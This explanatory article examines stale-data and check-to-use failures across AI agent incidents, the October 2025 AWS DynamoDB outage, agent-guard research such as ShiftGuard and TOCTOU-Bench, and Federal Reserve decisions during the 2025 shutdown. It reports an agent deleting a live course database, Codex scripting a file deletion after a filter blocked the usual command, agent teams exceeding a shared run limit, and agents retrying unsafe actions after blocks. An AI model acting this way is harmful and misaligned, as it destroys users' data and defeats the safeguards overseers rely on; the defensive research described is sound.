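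When the researchers required user confirmation, none of the five models caused harm. Grigorev in effect approved the command, but he thought it covered only the duplicates, so confirmation helps only if it shows what the action will do. The study's results for warnings support this. A warning after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's harm rate to 2%. Notes of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left the five models' harm rates between 83% and 98%, and most of the harm remained when a note gave the fact without the consequence. A warning that "the state file has changed" might therefore do little, while "this command will delete the live course database" might have stopped both Claude and Grigorev.

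### What Grigorev changed

Grigorev no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He reviews each plan and runs it himself. He also moved the state file to Amazon's S3 storage, gave the new site its own Terraform project, and turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. Terraform's protection makes `terraform destroy` fail, but it stops working if somebody removes the database's entry from the configuration.

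He also set up backups outside Terraform's control and a nightly test of them. At about 3 a.m., a program creates a new database from the latest automated backup and runs a simple query on it. This checks that a working backup still exists. A query that counts the rows in one table shows that the database opens, but not that all its data is intact.

He kept development and production in one AWS account because separate accounts would be too much work for one person. For anything more serious, he recommends giving the agent no access to production at all, because a capable agent can often get around a blocked command. He cites a post he saw about OpenAI's Codex writing a Python script to delete files after a filter blocked the usual command.

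Filters did better in Kaya and colleagues' tests of scripted mistakes, which involved no AI model. A filter on dangerous commands matched restricted permissions on five of nine types of mistake, did better on three and worse on one. The filter had an advantage because the researchers wrote it alongside the list of mistakes, and a script doesn't try another method when a command is blocked. In the tests with live agents, restricted permissions ended the loss of original production data on Valkey but barely reduced it on four other databases, where agents still had permission to delete individual records.

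## A check made too early: the AWS outage of October 2025

Claude deleted the DataTalks.Club database without checking what its state file listed. Four months earlier, a program at Amazon Web Services checked its data before acting but still helped cause a worldwide outage. The program confirmed that its instructions were newer than the ones in use, but it took so long that this was no longer true by the time it carried them out.

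The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, 2025, and lasted about fourteen and a half hours. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Massive Amazon cloud outage has been resolved after disrupting internet use worldwide* (2025) lists Snapchat, Signal, Ring doorbells and the teaching platform Canvas among the services that failed. The tracking site DownDetector received over 11 million reports of problems at more than 2,500 companies. Its owner, Ookla, later raised the count to over 17 million and called the outage the most disruptive of the year, according to TechRadar's *Downtime caused historic issues in 2025* (2025).

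### How DynamoDB's addresses stay current

The outage started in DynamoDB, a database service that AWS rents to other companies and also uses itself. To connect to it, a computer looks up the service's name in the Domain Name System (DNS) and receives a numeric address. The address belongs to one of several hundred load balancers in the region, which spread requests across the servers behind them. Because Amazon keeps adding capacity and machines sometimes fail, software constantly updates the DNS records.

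AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two parts of that software. A program called the Planner monitors the load balancers and periodically writes a new plan, which lists the load balancers to use and how much traffic to send to each. Programs called Enactors put the plan into effect in Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. Three Enactors do the same job independently in separate groups of data centers, so the work continues if one fails.

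An Enactor takes the latest plan and checks once that it is newer than the previously applied plan. It then updates DynamoDB's domain names one by one. After the last update, it runs a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it just applied.

Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, gave more detail in a December 2025 talk, which Kazuya published as an automatic transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Each plan has its own set of DNS records, and the public name points to one set, so switching plans means changing a single pointer. The clean-up exists because old sets pile up and the team worried about running out of records. To change a name, an Enactor needs that name's lock, which only one Enactor can hold at a time. An Enactor that finds the lock taken waits and tries again.

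### How the address became empty

The table follows the order of events in AWS's summary. The plan numbers are ones Craig Howard made up to illustrate the talk.

| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in use at the main address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 110 is newer than the last plan applied | | An earlier plan |
| 2 | Waits repeatedly for locks | Applies plan 145 to every name | 145 |
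| 3 | Applies plan 110 to the main address | Starts deleting old plans | 110 |
| 4 | | Deletes plan 110 because of its age | None |

From then on, anyone who looked up DynamoDB in the region received a valid reply containing no addresses. The next update should have fixed this quickly, but every update also had to save a pointer to the plan in use, so that engineers could return to it if the new one was bad. There was no longer a plan to point to, so that step failed. Route 53 applies the changes in an update all together or not at all, so the rest of the update failed too, and engineers had to restore the records by hand.

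Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that Amazon had added every mechanism involved to make the system more reliable: the spare Enactors, the locks, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the saved pointer.

Both Enactors acted on outdated information. The slow one relied on its check from step 1. The fast one deleted plan 110, assuming that a plan that old could not be in use, which had been true moments earlier. In *What caused the large AWS outage?*, Gergely Orosz writes that the clean-up detected that an old plan was in use and deleted it for that reason. AWS's summary instead describes a clean-up that chose plans by age, and it mentions no test of whether a plan was in use.

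### Why one check seemed enough

An Enactor normally finishes quickly, so its plan is still the newest, or nearly the newest, when it makes the last change. Installing a slightly older plan does little harm, because the next update replaces it. Craig Howard said the team had considered that case but had never imagined a plan as old as this one.

Nothing limited how long an Enactor could rely on its check, although the locks had an expiry time. The team expected the Enactors to lose the competition for locks about equally often, but this time one of them lost several times in a row. If two Enactors compete and each is equally likely to win, a given Enactor will lose ten times in a row about once in every thousand attempts. If it waits one second after the first loss and doubles the wait each time, the ten waits add up to 17 minutes. Each further loss is half as likely but doubles the delay,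 so very long delays are much more common than the system's usual speed would suggest.

The effect of a delay depends on how fast new plans appear. Suppose the Planner writes plans at random times, averaging one a minute, and the other Enactors apply each one immediately. The chance that the slow Enactor's check is out of date after *t* minutes is then 1 − exp(−*t*), the formula used earlier for an ageing stock record. Suppose also that the clean-up deletes any plan at least 30 versions old. The chance of exactly *k* new plans in *t* minutes is exp(−*t*) × *t*ᵏ / *k*!, and summing this over all *k* from 30 upwards gives the last column.

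| Time since the check | Chance that a newer plan is in use | Chance that the old plan is due for deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 15% | Practically zero |
| 1 minute | 63% | Practically zero |
| 10 minutes | Over 99.9% | 1 in 4 million |
| 20 minutes | Over 99.9% | 2% |
| 30 minutes | Over 99.9% | 52% |
| 40 minutes | Over 99.9% | 96% |

With these figures, the check is probably out of date after a minute, but for a long time this carries almost no risk. But doubling the delay from 10 minutes to 20 makes the dangerous case almost 90,000 times as likely. The engineers could therefore have learned very little about the risk of a long delay from years of trouble-free operation with short ones. An outage also required a coincidence, since the slow Enactor had to install the old plan before the clean-up removed it.

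### Time of check to time of use

Programmers have known this kind of error for decades as "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU. It is a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order of events. In the standard example, from the Unix operating system, a program with administrator rights checks whether a user is allowed to write to a file, confirms that they are, and then opens the file. Between the check and the opening, the user replaces the file with a link to the system's password file, so the program writes to the password file instead.

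In the early 1990s, attackers could exploit a race of this kind in a Unix mail program. In 2004, Drew Dean and Alan Hu proved that no portable, deterministic method can make the standard Unix pair of calls, one to check a file and one to open it, safe from such races. Newer systems have the problem too. In 2023, a team at a hacking contest used a TOCTOU flaw to break into a component of a Tesla Model 3.

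Attackers have also found ways to lengthen the gap between a program's check of a file and its use of the file. For example, they can place the file inside many nested folders that the computer must read from disk, which makes the program wait. Competition for the locks had the same effect at Amazon, without an attacker. In both cases, the program could not control how long the result of its check would have to stay valid.

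### From three hours to more than fourteen

AWS reports that its engineers traced the problem to DynamoDB's DNS records by 12:38 a.m. and restored them by 2:25 a.m. Customers could reconnect over the next fifteen minutes, as their computers discarded stored copies of the empty reply. Those copies were stale data too, and Craig Howard noted that DNS tends to store the absence of a record for longer than it stores a record.

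Other services took much longer to recover, partly because of their own freshness checks. EC2, which rents out virtual servers, confirms the state of each physical machine every few minutes and renews a "lease" on it. The confirmation depends on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the outage. EC2 does not start new virtual servers on a machine without a lease. When DynamoDB returned, so many machines needed leases at once that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers cleared the backlog by limiting new work and restarting the lease software, and every machine had a lease again by 5:28 a.m.

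New virtual servers then started without working network connections because their settings were stuck in a backlog. The system that tests load balancers put some of these servers into service too early, and its tests failed even where the equipment was healthy. In response, software automatically took working capacity out of use. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off that automatic response, which ended the connection errors. For several hours, testing servers before their network settings had arrived did more harm than not testing them at all.

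EC2 was back to normal at 1:50 p.m., and AWS says the event ended at 2:20 p.m., though it did not finish restoring some customers' data warehouses until 4:05 the next morning. *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), by the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, attributes the outage's length to the order of the repairs. Each system could start to recover only after the one it depended on, and then had to work through its own backlog.

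### What Amazon changed

Amazon turned off the Planner and the Enactors in every region because the same race could have happened anywhere. The existing addresses kept working without them. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* (2025), which covered AWS's summary, reported that the company was still promising to fix the race and add protections against incorrect plans. Craig Howard later said in his talk that engineers had a tested fix on October 22, installed it in the first region on October 24 and had it running everywhere by October 28. Neither the summary nor the talk describes the fix.

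To test it, the team built a formal model, a mathematical description of the system that lets software check every possible order of events. The original design did not contain the race. Small later changes to the code had introduced it, so a model built at the start would not have revealed it. The engineers' understanding of their system had gone stale, and they needed to compare the model with the running code, which they did with help from Amazon's AI assistant, Q.

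Craig Howard also regretted identifying plans by long random codes, which made the repair harder for tired engineers. Unlike consecutive numbers, these codes do not show which of two plans is older.

The Planner could also write fewer plans. Most new plans dealt with added capacity or routine shifts in traffic, which could have waited. Craig Howard said that the race would never have been discovered if the Planner had written plans less often. In the example above, one plan every ten minutes would leave an Enactor that was 30 minutes late about three versions behind instead of 30. The team had reservations about handling urgent changes separately from routine ones, since a process that is rarely used may not work when it is needed.

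### Three ways to close the gap

The simplest remedy is to repeat the check before each change. If a hundredth of a second passes between the check and the change, and plans appear once a minute, the chance that a newer plan arrives in that time is about 1 in 6,000, and the chance that thirty arrive is negligible. The Enactor must repeat the check after it obtains the lock, because the long delay came from waiting for the lock. A program can also stall after the second check, so this remedy makes the failure very unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

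Making the check and the change a single step rules out the overwriting. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, built a small model from AWS's summary, with one Planner and two Enactors. The model checker found an order of events in which the faster Enactor applies plan 4, the slower one then installs plan 3, and the clean-up deletes plan 3. The race disappeared when Younas made the relevant steps indivisible. Murat Demirbas, in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025), adapted this model and found no race as long as an Enactor received a plan, applied it and cleaned up in one uninterrupted step. The race appeared when he split the work into three steps. Both models are simplified guesses at Amazon's system, but they agree with the company's account.

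Demirbas points out that splitting the work lets Enactors run in parallel instead of waiting for each other's slow operations. However, only the comparison and the change of one pointer have to happen as a single indivisible step. Route 53 seems to allow this already. Every batch of changes begins by deleting the lock record in the exact form the Enactor expects, and the whole batch fails if that record has changed. An Enactor could treat the pointer to the current plan in the same way. This would be a version check, which blocks an action if the record it relies on has changed at all since it was read.

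A third remedy is to refuse to delete a plan in use. This is a condition check, which blocks an action only if the facts that make it safe no longer hold. It protects the step where a mistake was hard to undo. The next update could have replaced an old plan, but engineers needed more than two and a half hours to repair an empty address. Until that update, customers would have used plan 110's list of load balancers, which might have been slow but would probably have worked. The check would also help if an old plan came into use for another reason, such as an engineer deliberately going back to it.

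This rule can still fail if the clean-up finds that plan 110 is not in use and the slow Enactor installs it a moment later, because the deletion then empties the address. The test and the deletion therefore also have to be one step. If Amazon could have had only one of these protections, the guard on deletion would probably have been better, because it doesn't require anyone to foresee how an old plan might come back.

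### Gaps in an AI agent's work

The Enactors were ordinary programs following fixed rules, not language models, so their failure is no evidence about whether an AI agent would think to check. But an agent that does check has the same problem, because the data can change between the check and the action, and that gap can be far longer than it was for the Enactors. In the tests based on real incidents, requiring a person's confirmation prevented all harm, but waiting for confirmation also gives the data more time to change. Suppose the wholesaler's agent queries the stock database on Friday evening, asks a manager to approve the $5,000 order and receives the approval 60 hours later. At the earlier rate of one change every 50 hours, there is a 70% chance that the record has changed by then.

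The agent should therefore query the database again after the approval arrives. Better still, the ordering software could accept the order only if the facts the manager approved still hold at that moment. Researchers have since tested this kind of guard with AI agents.

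## Checking at the moment of writing: the ShiftGuard experiments

Databases offered this kind of guard long before AI agents existed. In 1981 H. T. Kung and John Robinson described optimistic concurrency control, in which a program reads what it needs, works without locking anyone else out, and checks as it writes that nothing it read has changed. If something has changed, the program starts again. The method is called optimistic because it assumes conflicts will be rare. The pessimistic alternative locks the record from the first read, so nobody at the wholesaler could update the stock figure all weekend while the agent waited for its manager. Web servers and DynamoDB now offer optimistic checks as a standard option.

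Such a check blocks an action after any change to the record, including changes that don't matter. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how often these unnecessary blocks occur and what a more selective check misses. They called the test ShiftGuard, released it in September 2026 and later extended it to a real database.

### Promoting a snapshot

In the ShiftGuard example, an agent manages snapshots, which are saved copies of a dataset, and can promote one to be the copy other programs use. It reads that one snapshot has passed validation, that policy allows its promotion, and that nobody has promoted it yet. The snapshot's record is at version 17. Before the agent's command to promote it arrives, another program writes to the database.

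| What the other program does | Whole-system check | Version check | Condition check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records that the snapshot failed validation (version 18) | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Adds an audit note to the snapshot's record (version 18) | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Writes a monitoring note elsewhere (still version 17) | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

The whole-system check uses one counter that rises with every change anywhere in the database. The version check uses the counter on the snapshot's own record. The condition check tests whether the snapshot is still valid, intact, unpromoted and permitted by policy, without using either counter.

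In PostgreSQL, the database used in the later experiments, each check can be part of the write. The agent's software sends a single instruction that amounts to "mark this snapshot as promoted where its version is still 17", or "where its validation is still PASSED and nobody has promoted it". The database tests the condition against the record it is about to change, and changes nothing if the condition is false. This leaves no gap between the check and the write, unlike in the Amazon software that installed an old plan.

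### Forcing a change into the gap

ShiftGuard covers sixteen operations, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file, granting someone a role and disabling a former employee's account. Each operation comes with written conditions like those for the snapshot. The researchers paired harmful changes with harmless ones that looked the same to the agent.

Three small open models (Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B) each proposed 1,152 actions, 3,456 in total. The researchers saved these proposals and replayed them under every guard, so any difference in results came from the guards. They also ran a scripted test without a model, in which the proposed action was always correct for the state the agent had seen. This test had 3,520 decisions per guard, spread evenly over eleven situations. Whenever there was a gap between check and use, the other program's write landed in it.

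| Guard in the scripted test | Unsafe writes, share of all decisions | Harmless changes blocked | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 0.22 ms |
| Separate re-read, then write | 45.5% | 0% | 0.30 ms |
| Whole-system check | 0% | 100% | 0.13 ms |
| Version check | 0% | 80% | 0.10 ms |
| Condition check | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |

The separate re-read was useless here because the change always arrived just after it.

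These percentages depend on the mix of situations the researchers chose. Five of the eleven situations involved a harmful change, so the 45.5% figure means that every unguarded write in those five went wrong. The version check blocked writes after 80% of the harmless changes because those changes altered the record the agent was writing to. Both figures could be very different in another database.

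The condition check's perfect score is nearly guaranteed by definition, because Zheng and colleagues classed a change as harmless if the written conditions still held after it, and the guard tests those same conditions. The result shows that the guard works as designed and takes a fifth of a millisecond, but it can't show whether the written conditions are the right ones.

Needless blocks can still create a lot of extra work. In the earlier example of a 60-hour wait for approval, the stock record has a 70% chance of changing. If one change in five matters, the chance of a change that matters is only 21%. A version check would therefore needlessly stop nearly half of all orders, and the agent would have to go back to the manager each time.

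### Conditions nobody wrote down

Zheng and colleagues also tried five hazards that the written conditions didn't cover. In each, something changed after the agent's reading:

- a new job came to depend on a file the agent was about to delete
- an approval for a new role expired
- somebody promoted a newer snapshot of the same data
- another program started replacing the same password or key
- the quota for extra workers ran out

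The ShiftGuard experiments ran each hazard twenty times, and the condition check let all 100 unsafe writes through. The version check stopped three of the five hazards, because those three changed the record the agent was writing to. It missed the file dependency and the quota, which the database stores in other tables.

The best argument for version checks is that they can catch a danger their designers never thought of, provided it changes the record, whereas a condition check catches only what somebody foresaw and wrote down correctly. When the researchers left out the policy condition, a fifth of the harmful changes got through. The same share got through when the guard read the policy from an outdated copy, so a freshness check can itself rely on stale data.

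Adding the missing condition isn't always enough. The researchers told the database to delete a file only if no job depended on it. This worked when the dependency had already been saved. But when another program was still saving it, the database deleted the file in all 100 trials, because it checked the condition against the data as it was before the save. The failures stopped only when both programs had to take the same lock first. Enforcing a condition that spans several records therefore requires every program that can break it to cooperate.

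*Incremental Consistency Execution for Autonomous Intelligent Systems* (2026) proposes using both kinds of check. Its gate blocks an action if the version of any relevant input has changed. For payments, commands to industrial equipment and other irreversible actions, it also repeats the authorization and safety checks every time. Whether the version check is worth the extra blocks depends on the stakes. If going back to the manager costs the wholesaler $10, needless blocks add about $5 to the average order in the example above. The version check would cover that cost by catching one unforeseen $5,000 mistake in every thousand orders.

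### Version numbers and confidence from the model

A version check requires the version number of the data the agent read. The software can record this number when it serves the reading, or the model can include it in its proposal. In the replays, ShiftGuard's version check let no unsafe writes through when it used the software's number, but let them through in 4.9% of decisions when it used the model's.

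Phi-4-mini accounts for all of that 4.9%. In 43.7% of its proposals it gave a version other than the one it had seen, and 14.7% of its decisions ended in an unsafe write. Suppose it reads version 17 but puts 18 in its proposal. If a failed validation then moves the record to version 18, the numbers match and the promotion goes ahead. The other two models copied the version number correctly and had no unsafe writes in this replay. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-3B, did as badly as Phi-4-mini on one set of proposals and twice as badly on another. Larger models make this mistake less often, but software can avoid it altogether by recording which version the model read.

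The models' stated confidence did not help predict which actions were unsafe. On AUROC, a standard score, 1 means that confidence separates safe from unsafe actions perfectly and 0.5 is no better than chance. The three models scored between 0.41 and 0.57, and two larger ones, with 27 and 31 billion weights, scored 0.53 and 0.49. This was expected because nothing in a model's input could have revealed the change that determined whether an action was safe.

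*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves a general version of this point. If several situations look identical to an agent and each calls for a different action, no amount of reasoning can guarantee the right one. With three such situations, the best guaranteed success rate is one in three. Heng tested this with GPT-6 Sol, a far stronger model than any in ShiftGuard. The model read a log of 60 changes to a shared setting and had to name the current version. It got all 40 tasks right when it could see the last event, but only between 12 and 17 when that event was hidden, where chance would give about 13. Longer reasoning, a second reviewer and majority voting made no significant difference. A tool that could read the hidden event brought the score back to 40.

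A stronger model can therefore make better use of a fresh reading, but it still needs one, and no model can detect changes that happen after its last reading. This is the main reason to put the final check in the software that carries out the action.

Another of Heng's experiments suggests that agents may exceed a limit even when they have current information, if nothing enforces it. Teams of GPT-6 Sol agents shared a limit of 20 command runs. They exceeded it in all five trials without a live count of the runs and in four of five with one, although the count cut the median from 70 runs to 29. No team exceeded the limit when the software blocked the twenty-first run. An earlier version of that guard had made no difference because it counted something other than the runs that the test scored.

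### What a blocked agent does next

After a block, an agent may try again. Zheng and colleagues studied 1,839 blocks in which every retry would have been unsafe, and varied the notice that four small models received.

| Content of the notice | Unsafe retries |
|---|---|
| The version has changed, with a reading from a copy that may lag behind | 48.2% |
| The version has changed, with the current state | 26.6% |
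| A condition has failed, with the current state | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed and its current value | 1.6% |

The models differed widely. Qwen3-4B's retry rate fell from 26.9% to 1.2% when it was given the current state. Llama-3.2-3B still retried in 86.7% of cases with that information, but this fell to 13.3% when the notice explained that a condition had failed. This fits the earlier evidence that agents respond to warnings that name a hazard and its consequence. The last step in the table is less certain to matter, because its 3.6-point difference is below the five-point minimum the researchers set in advance.

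In this experiment the guard stayed in place, so a retry only wasted effort. Under a version check, a retry could do harm. If the agent reads the record again, the software notes version 18, and an unchanged request to promote the snapshot then carries the right number and passes the check. A condition check would still stop the request, because the validation result is still a failure.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, found a gap of this kind in their own system. MemTX treats the memory that several agents share as a database, in which a new note remains tentative until it passes a series of checks. One check rejects a note based on a reading from before somebody else's correction. In a set of harder tests, agents resubmitted rejected notes in a new transaction. The new reading included the correction, so the check no longer treated the old claim as stale, and MemTX fell back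 on comparing the two sources' authority. With three of the five models, neither MemTX nor any of the eight rival systems caught the stale writes in these tests.

After a block, the agent should therefore reconsider its decision as well as reread the data. Software can help by refusing an identical request unless the agent, or a person, explains why the change in the data doesn't matter.

### How often a change lands in the gap

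The scripted test made a change between the agents' reading and writing every time, so it gives little indication of how often that would happen by chance. Zheng and colleagues ran a second test in which other programs made changes at random times. In its busiest setting, sixteen programs each wrote twenty times a second while the agents paused for 0.3 seconds between reading and writing.

Without a guard, up to 66% of attempts were unsafe. With a plain re-read just before the write, 0.2% were unsafe in the worst setting, or one attempt in 400. The formula for ageing records explains the difference. A change occurred during about three quarters of the 0.3-second pauses, which implies that a given record changed about 4.6 times per second. At that rate, the chance of a change during the roughly 0.3 milliseconds taken by the re-read and write together is about one in 700.

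For the wholesaler, the remaining risk is far smaller. If the stock record changes once every fifty hours and a second passes between the last query and the order, the chance of a change that matters is about one in 900,000. On a $5,000 order, eliminating that risk is worth about half a cent. Most of the benefit comes from reading the record again just before ordering. Making the check and the write a single step matters more when a system handles millions of actions, when a program can stall between the two (as at Amazon), or when an attacker can choose the timing.

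The random test also shows that version checks block more attempts needlessly when more of the changes are harmless. In the busiest setting, the share of attempts blocked needlessly rose from 4.8% when one change in ten was harmless to 45.5% when seven in ten were.

Attackers are the concern of Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, who built a test called TOCTOU-Bench. It has 66 office tasks, such as reading a calendar and then booking a meeting, and in 56 of them somebody could change the data between two of the agent's steps. They tried three defenses with GPT-4o:

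- **Rewriting the user's request** to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- **Monitoring the agent's tool calls** for risky pairs caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's model solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans.
- **Fusing two tools into one**, so that the model no longer had to think between check and action, cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

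With all three in place, the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight to five of the 66 tasks, which could easily be chance. The shorter gap is more convincing. Lilienthal and Hong describe the fused tools as atomic, meaning indivisible, but running two calls in quick succession doesn't stop another program from acting between them. Fusing gives roughly the same protection as ShiftGuard's plain re-read, which works well against accidental changes but less well against someone waiting to exploit the gap.

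### Everything the agent relied on

An agent deciding whether to order pumps may have read a stock record, a supplier's quote and an email from a builder. Optimistic concurrency control requires the software to check all of them. Heng points out that for a language model, the check must cover everything in its context that influenced the proposal, including a quote it read five turns earlier.

GPT-6 Sol failed in this way in a simulation of a telephone company's customer service. In two of the tasks, a figure in the customer's account changed after the agent had read it. The agent never checked the figure again, and software that tested three policy rules against the current account let it act on the old figure in all ten runs. When the software also compared the version of everything the agent had read with the current version, the agent acted on the old figure in none of ten runs.

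It is less clear whether the old figure did any harm. The benchmark's grader gave full marks to all ten runs with the ordinary policy checks. Heng counts acting on a superseded reading as a violation whether or not it causes harm, but some of those changes may have been harmless by Zheng and colleagues' standard.

The two papers also differ on how to treat a source whose version changes but whose value doesn't. Heng built a small data pipeline in which eight sources each fed three later results. Before the agent's work was saved, one source was reissued as a new revision with the same value. Checks that compared only values accepted the work in all eight cases, while checks that also looked at which revision the results came from rejected it in all eight. Heng calls the accepted work unsafe because it cites a revision that is no longer in force. In ShiftGuard, by contrast, blocking a promotion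 counts as an error when an audit note changes the version but leaves the snapshot valid and the relevant facts unchanged.

Either verdict can be right, depending on the rules for the action. If a supplier reissues a quote at the same price under a new number, an agent that only needs to know the price can go ahead, unless it is placing an order and the supplier rejects orders that cite an expired quote. The remedy is to add "this order cites the current quote" to the written conditions. Heng's eight cases were all scripted, so they show how value checks fail but not how often.

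A check before writing also can't detect later changes. In another of Heng's tests, an agent's change was silently undone after it was made. With policy checks alone, the agent usually treated the work as done and completed the task properly in only about one run in fifteen. When the software monitored for the reversal and sent a single notice, the agent repeated the change in all fifteen runs.

### Holding back what can't be undone

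Some tasks combine steps that an agent can reverse with others that it can't. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent booking a holiday. It reserves a hotel, a flight and a car, all of which it can cancel, and then emails the customer a confirmation, which it can't take back. The paper's system, also called Atomix, makes the reservations immediately but holds the email until every step has succeeded and no earlier conflicting work is still under way. If any of the data the agent read has gone stale in the meantime, the system discards the email and cancels the bookings.

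The test used 500 emails that should not have been sent, because a step had failed, a reading was out of date or something else had called for a halt. Without protection, all 500 were sent. A system that ran every step immediately and tried to undo it afterwards sent 400. Atomix sent none, and it still sent all 500 emails in a matching set that should have gone out. Two older techniques also blocked all the unwanted emails, so the results support holding back irreversible actions rather than Atomix in particular, although Atomix needed less code for each tool. When a developer had wrongly labelled the email as reversible, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails were sent.

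Mohammadi and colleagues also measured how many agents optimistic checks reject when agents compete. When four agents tried to change the same order at once, the check rejected three of them, and with eight agents it rejected seven. An ordinary program can retry in milliseconds, but a rejected AI agent may have to plan its task again.

MemTX blocks refunds, outgoing emails and other irreversible actions while the shared memory contains a tentative note that the agent's transaction hasn't taken into account. This includes the agent's own unfinished notes. In 24 simulated refund cases, MemTX was the only one of nine systems to cause no wrong refunds with any of the five models. With GPT-5.5, the next-best system completed half of the cases and caused harm in a quarter.

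Those results come from the weaker form of the gate. A stricter form also requires at least one record in memory to have passed every check, but Li and colleagues found that a record unrelated to the refund satisfies that requirement. Neither form establishes that the facts behind this refund are current, whereas a condition check on the refund itself would.

### Actions outside the database

ShiftGuard's operations all change records in one database, which can test a condition and make the change in a single step. The wholesaler's order goes to a supplier, and the wholesaler's database can't make another company's actions conditional.

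The firm can still use its database to prevent clashes between colleagues. Before contacting the supplier, the agent's software writes "forty pumps on order" to the stock record, but only if nothing is on order yet. If two agents try this at once, only one succeeds, and that agent's software then sends the order. This works only if every buyer uses the same record, so an employee who telephones the supplier directly could still duplicate the order.

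If the supplier's reply gets lost, the software has no record of whether the order went through. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends saving an identifier before sending the request and reusing it on any retry. A supplier's system that recognizes the identifier can return the earlier result instead of shipping another forty pumps. This too depends on the supplier's system. Protection against a price rise or a discontinued model does as well, because the supplier would have to check price and availability when it accepts the order.

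Jarmak also explains why the protected system itself should make the final check. Suppose the firm reassigns the purchase to a second agent and the first is not notified. The first agent is behaving correctly given the information it has. Only the ordering system can refuse its order, by comparing the agent's assignment number with the current one.

Even a shared transaction system has limits. If a task includes two irreversible actions with different companies, such as a payment and a shipment, one has to go first. Mohammadi and colleagues note that if the second fails permanently, no software above the two services can restore the original state. Physical actions are even harder to handle. A database can reject a record that says a valve is open, but if somebody steps into the pipe after the command has gone out, the database can't stop the valve from opening. Only a sensor and an interlock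 on the valve could do that.

None of these guards can correct for a data lag either. Until somebody enters the colleague's noon order, the stock record's version stays the same and every written condition holds, so both kinds of check will let the agent buy the pumps.

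## Missing and revised statistics: the Federal Reserve in autumn 2025

An agent can't find a fact by checking if nobody has recorded it. The colleague's noon pump order will reach the stock database eventually, but nobody measured the US unemployment rate for October 2025, and nobody ever will. The federal government shut down from October 1 to November 12 because Congress had not agreed on its funding. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which measures employment and consumer prices, stopped nearly all its work. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, stayed open and had to set interest rates on October 29 and December 10.

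### What was missing

The dates in the table come from BLS's *Revised news release dates following the 2025 lapse in appropriations* and *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*.

| Report | Due | Published |
|---|---|---|
| September jobs | October 3 | November 20 |
| September consumer prices | October 15 | October 24 |
| October jobs | November 7 | Never as a report; job count on December 16 |
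| October consumer prices | November 13 | Never, apart from a few items |
| November jobs | December 5 | December 16 |
| November consumer prices | December 10 | December 18 |

The September jobs report had a longer data lag than usual, but BLS had finished collecting the answers before the shutdown began. October, however, has no unemployment rate. The rate comes from a survey that asks households about one particular week, and BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* confirms that the agency did not go back and ask later. BLS could still collect October's job count, which comes from employers' payrolls.

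On December 10, the newest official unemployment rate was for mid-September. On the normal schedule, the Federal Reserve would have had November's rate by then, and November's consumer price data would have come out that morning.

### Two cuts in the fog

The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee has two goals, stable prices and maximum employment. In autumn 2025, inflation above the committee's 2% target was a reason to keep rates up, while weakening hiring was a reason to cut them. On October 29 the committee cut its main rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to a range of 3.75% to 4%. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2025), two members voted against the decision. One wanted a half-point cut, and the other wanted no change.

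At the press conference, a reporter asked Chair Jerome Powell whether he might end up making policy by anecdote. Powell replied that the committee would "collect every scrap of data we can find". He then said of driving in fog, "You slow down." MNI's *Rough Transcript of Powell's Press Conference on Oct. 29, 2025* (2025) shows that he immediately added, "I am not committing to that." Many listeners still took the fog remark to mean there would be no rate cut in December.

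Powell named several substitutes for the missing figures, including states' counts of new unemployment claims, payroll data from ADP, Adobe's data on online prices, and the Beige Book, the Federal Reserve's summary of reports from businesses and other contacts. He thought these would reveal any large change in the economy but not the details.

ADP's figures show how much the accuracy of such substitutes can vary. ADP estimated that private employers added 42,000 jobs in October, close to the 52,000 that BLS later published. But for November it estimated a loss of 32,000, while BLS first reported a gain of 69,000. The committee had just received ADP's November estimate when it met in December.

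On December 10 the committee voted nine to three to cut interest rates by another quarter point. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Powell's Press Conference* (2025), a reporter asked why it hadn't waited until January, given the missing data. Powell said that the labor market had continued to cool and that inflation had come in slightly lower. Unemployment had risen by 0.3 percentage points between June and September. The official figures showed about 40,000 new jobs a month since April, but he thought they overstated job growth by about 60,000 a month, so employment was probably falling.

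The missing data may have had little effect on the outcome. Investors surveyed before the October meeting expected quarter-point cuts in October and December, and the Federal Reserve made both. But the missing data did contribute to the disagreement among policymakers. The Federal Reserve's December minutes record that some of those who favored no change, or could have supported it, wanted to see the large amount of data due over the following weeks.

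### How nowcasting works

Pieces of data are hard to combine by judgement because they arrive on different days, cover different periods and partly repeat each other. Nowcasting combines them with a statistical model. Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2008) set out the standard method in *Nowcasting*, which estimates current US output from monthly data.

The model starts with a large set of indicators, such as factory orders, retail sales and benefit claims. Most of them rise and fall with the economy, so the model summarises their common movement in a few numbers, called factors. It uses past data to estimate how strongly each indicator follows the factors and how the factors relate to the quantity of interest, such as current-quarter output. It can then forecast every indicator before its release.

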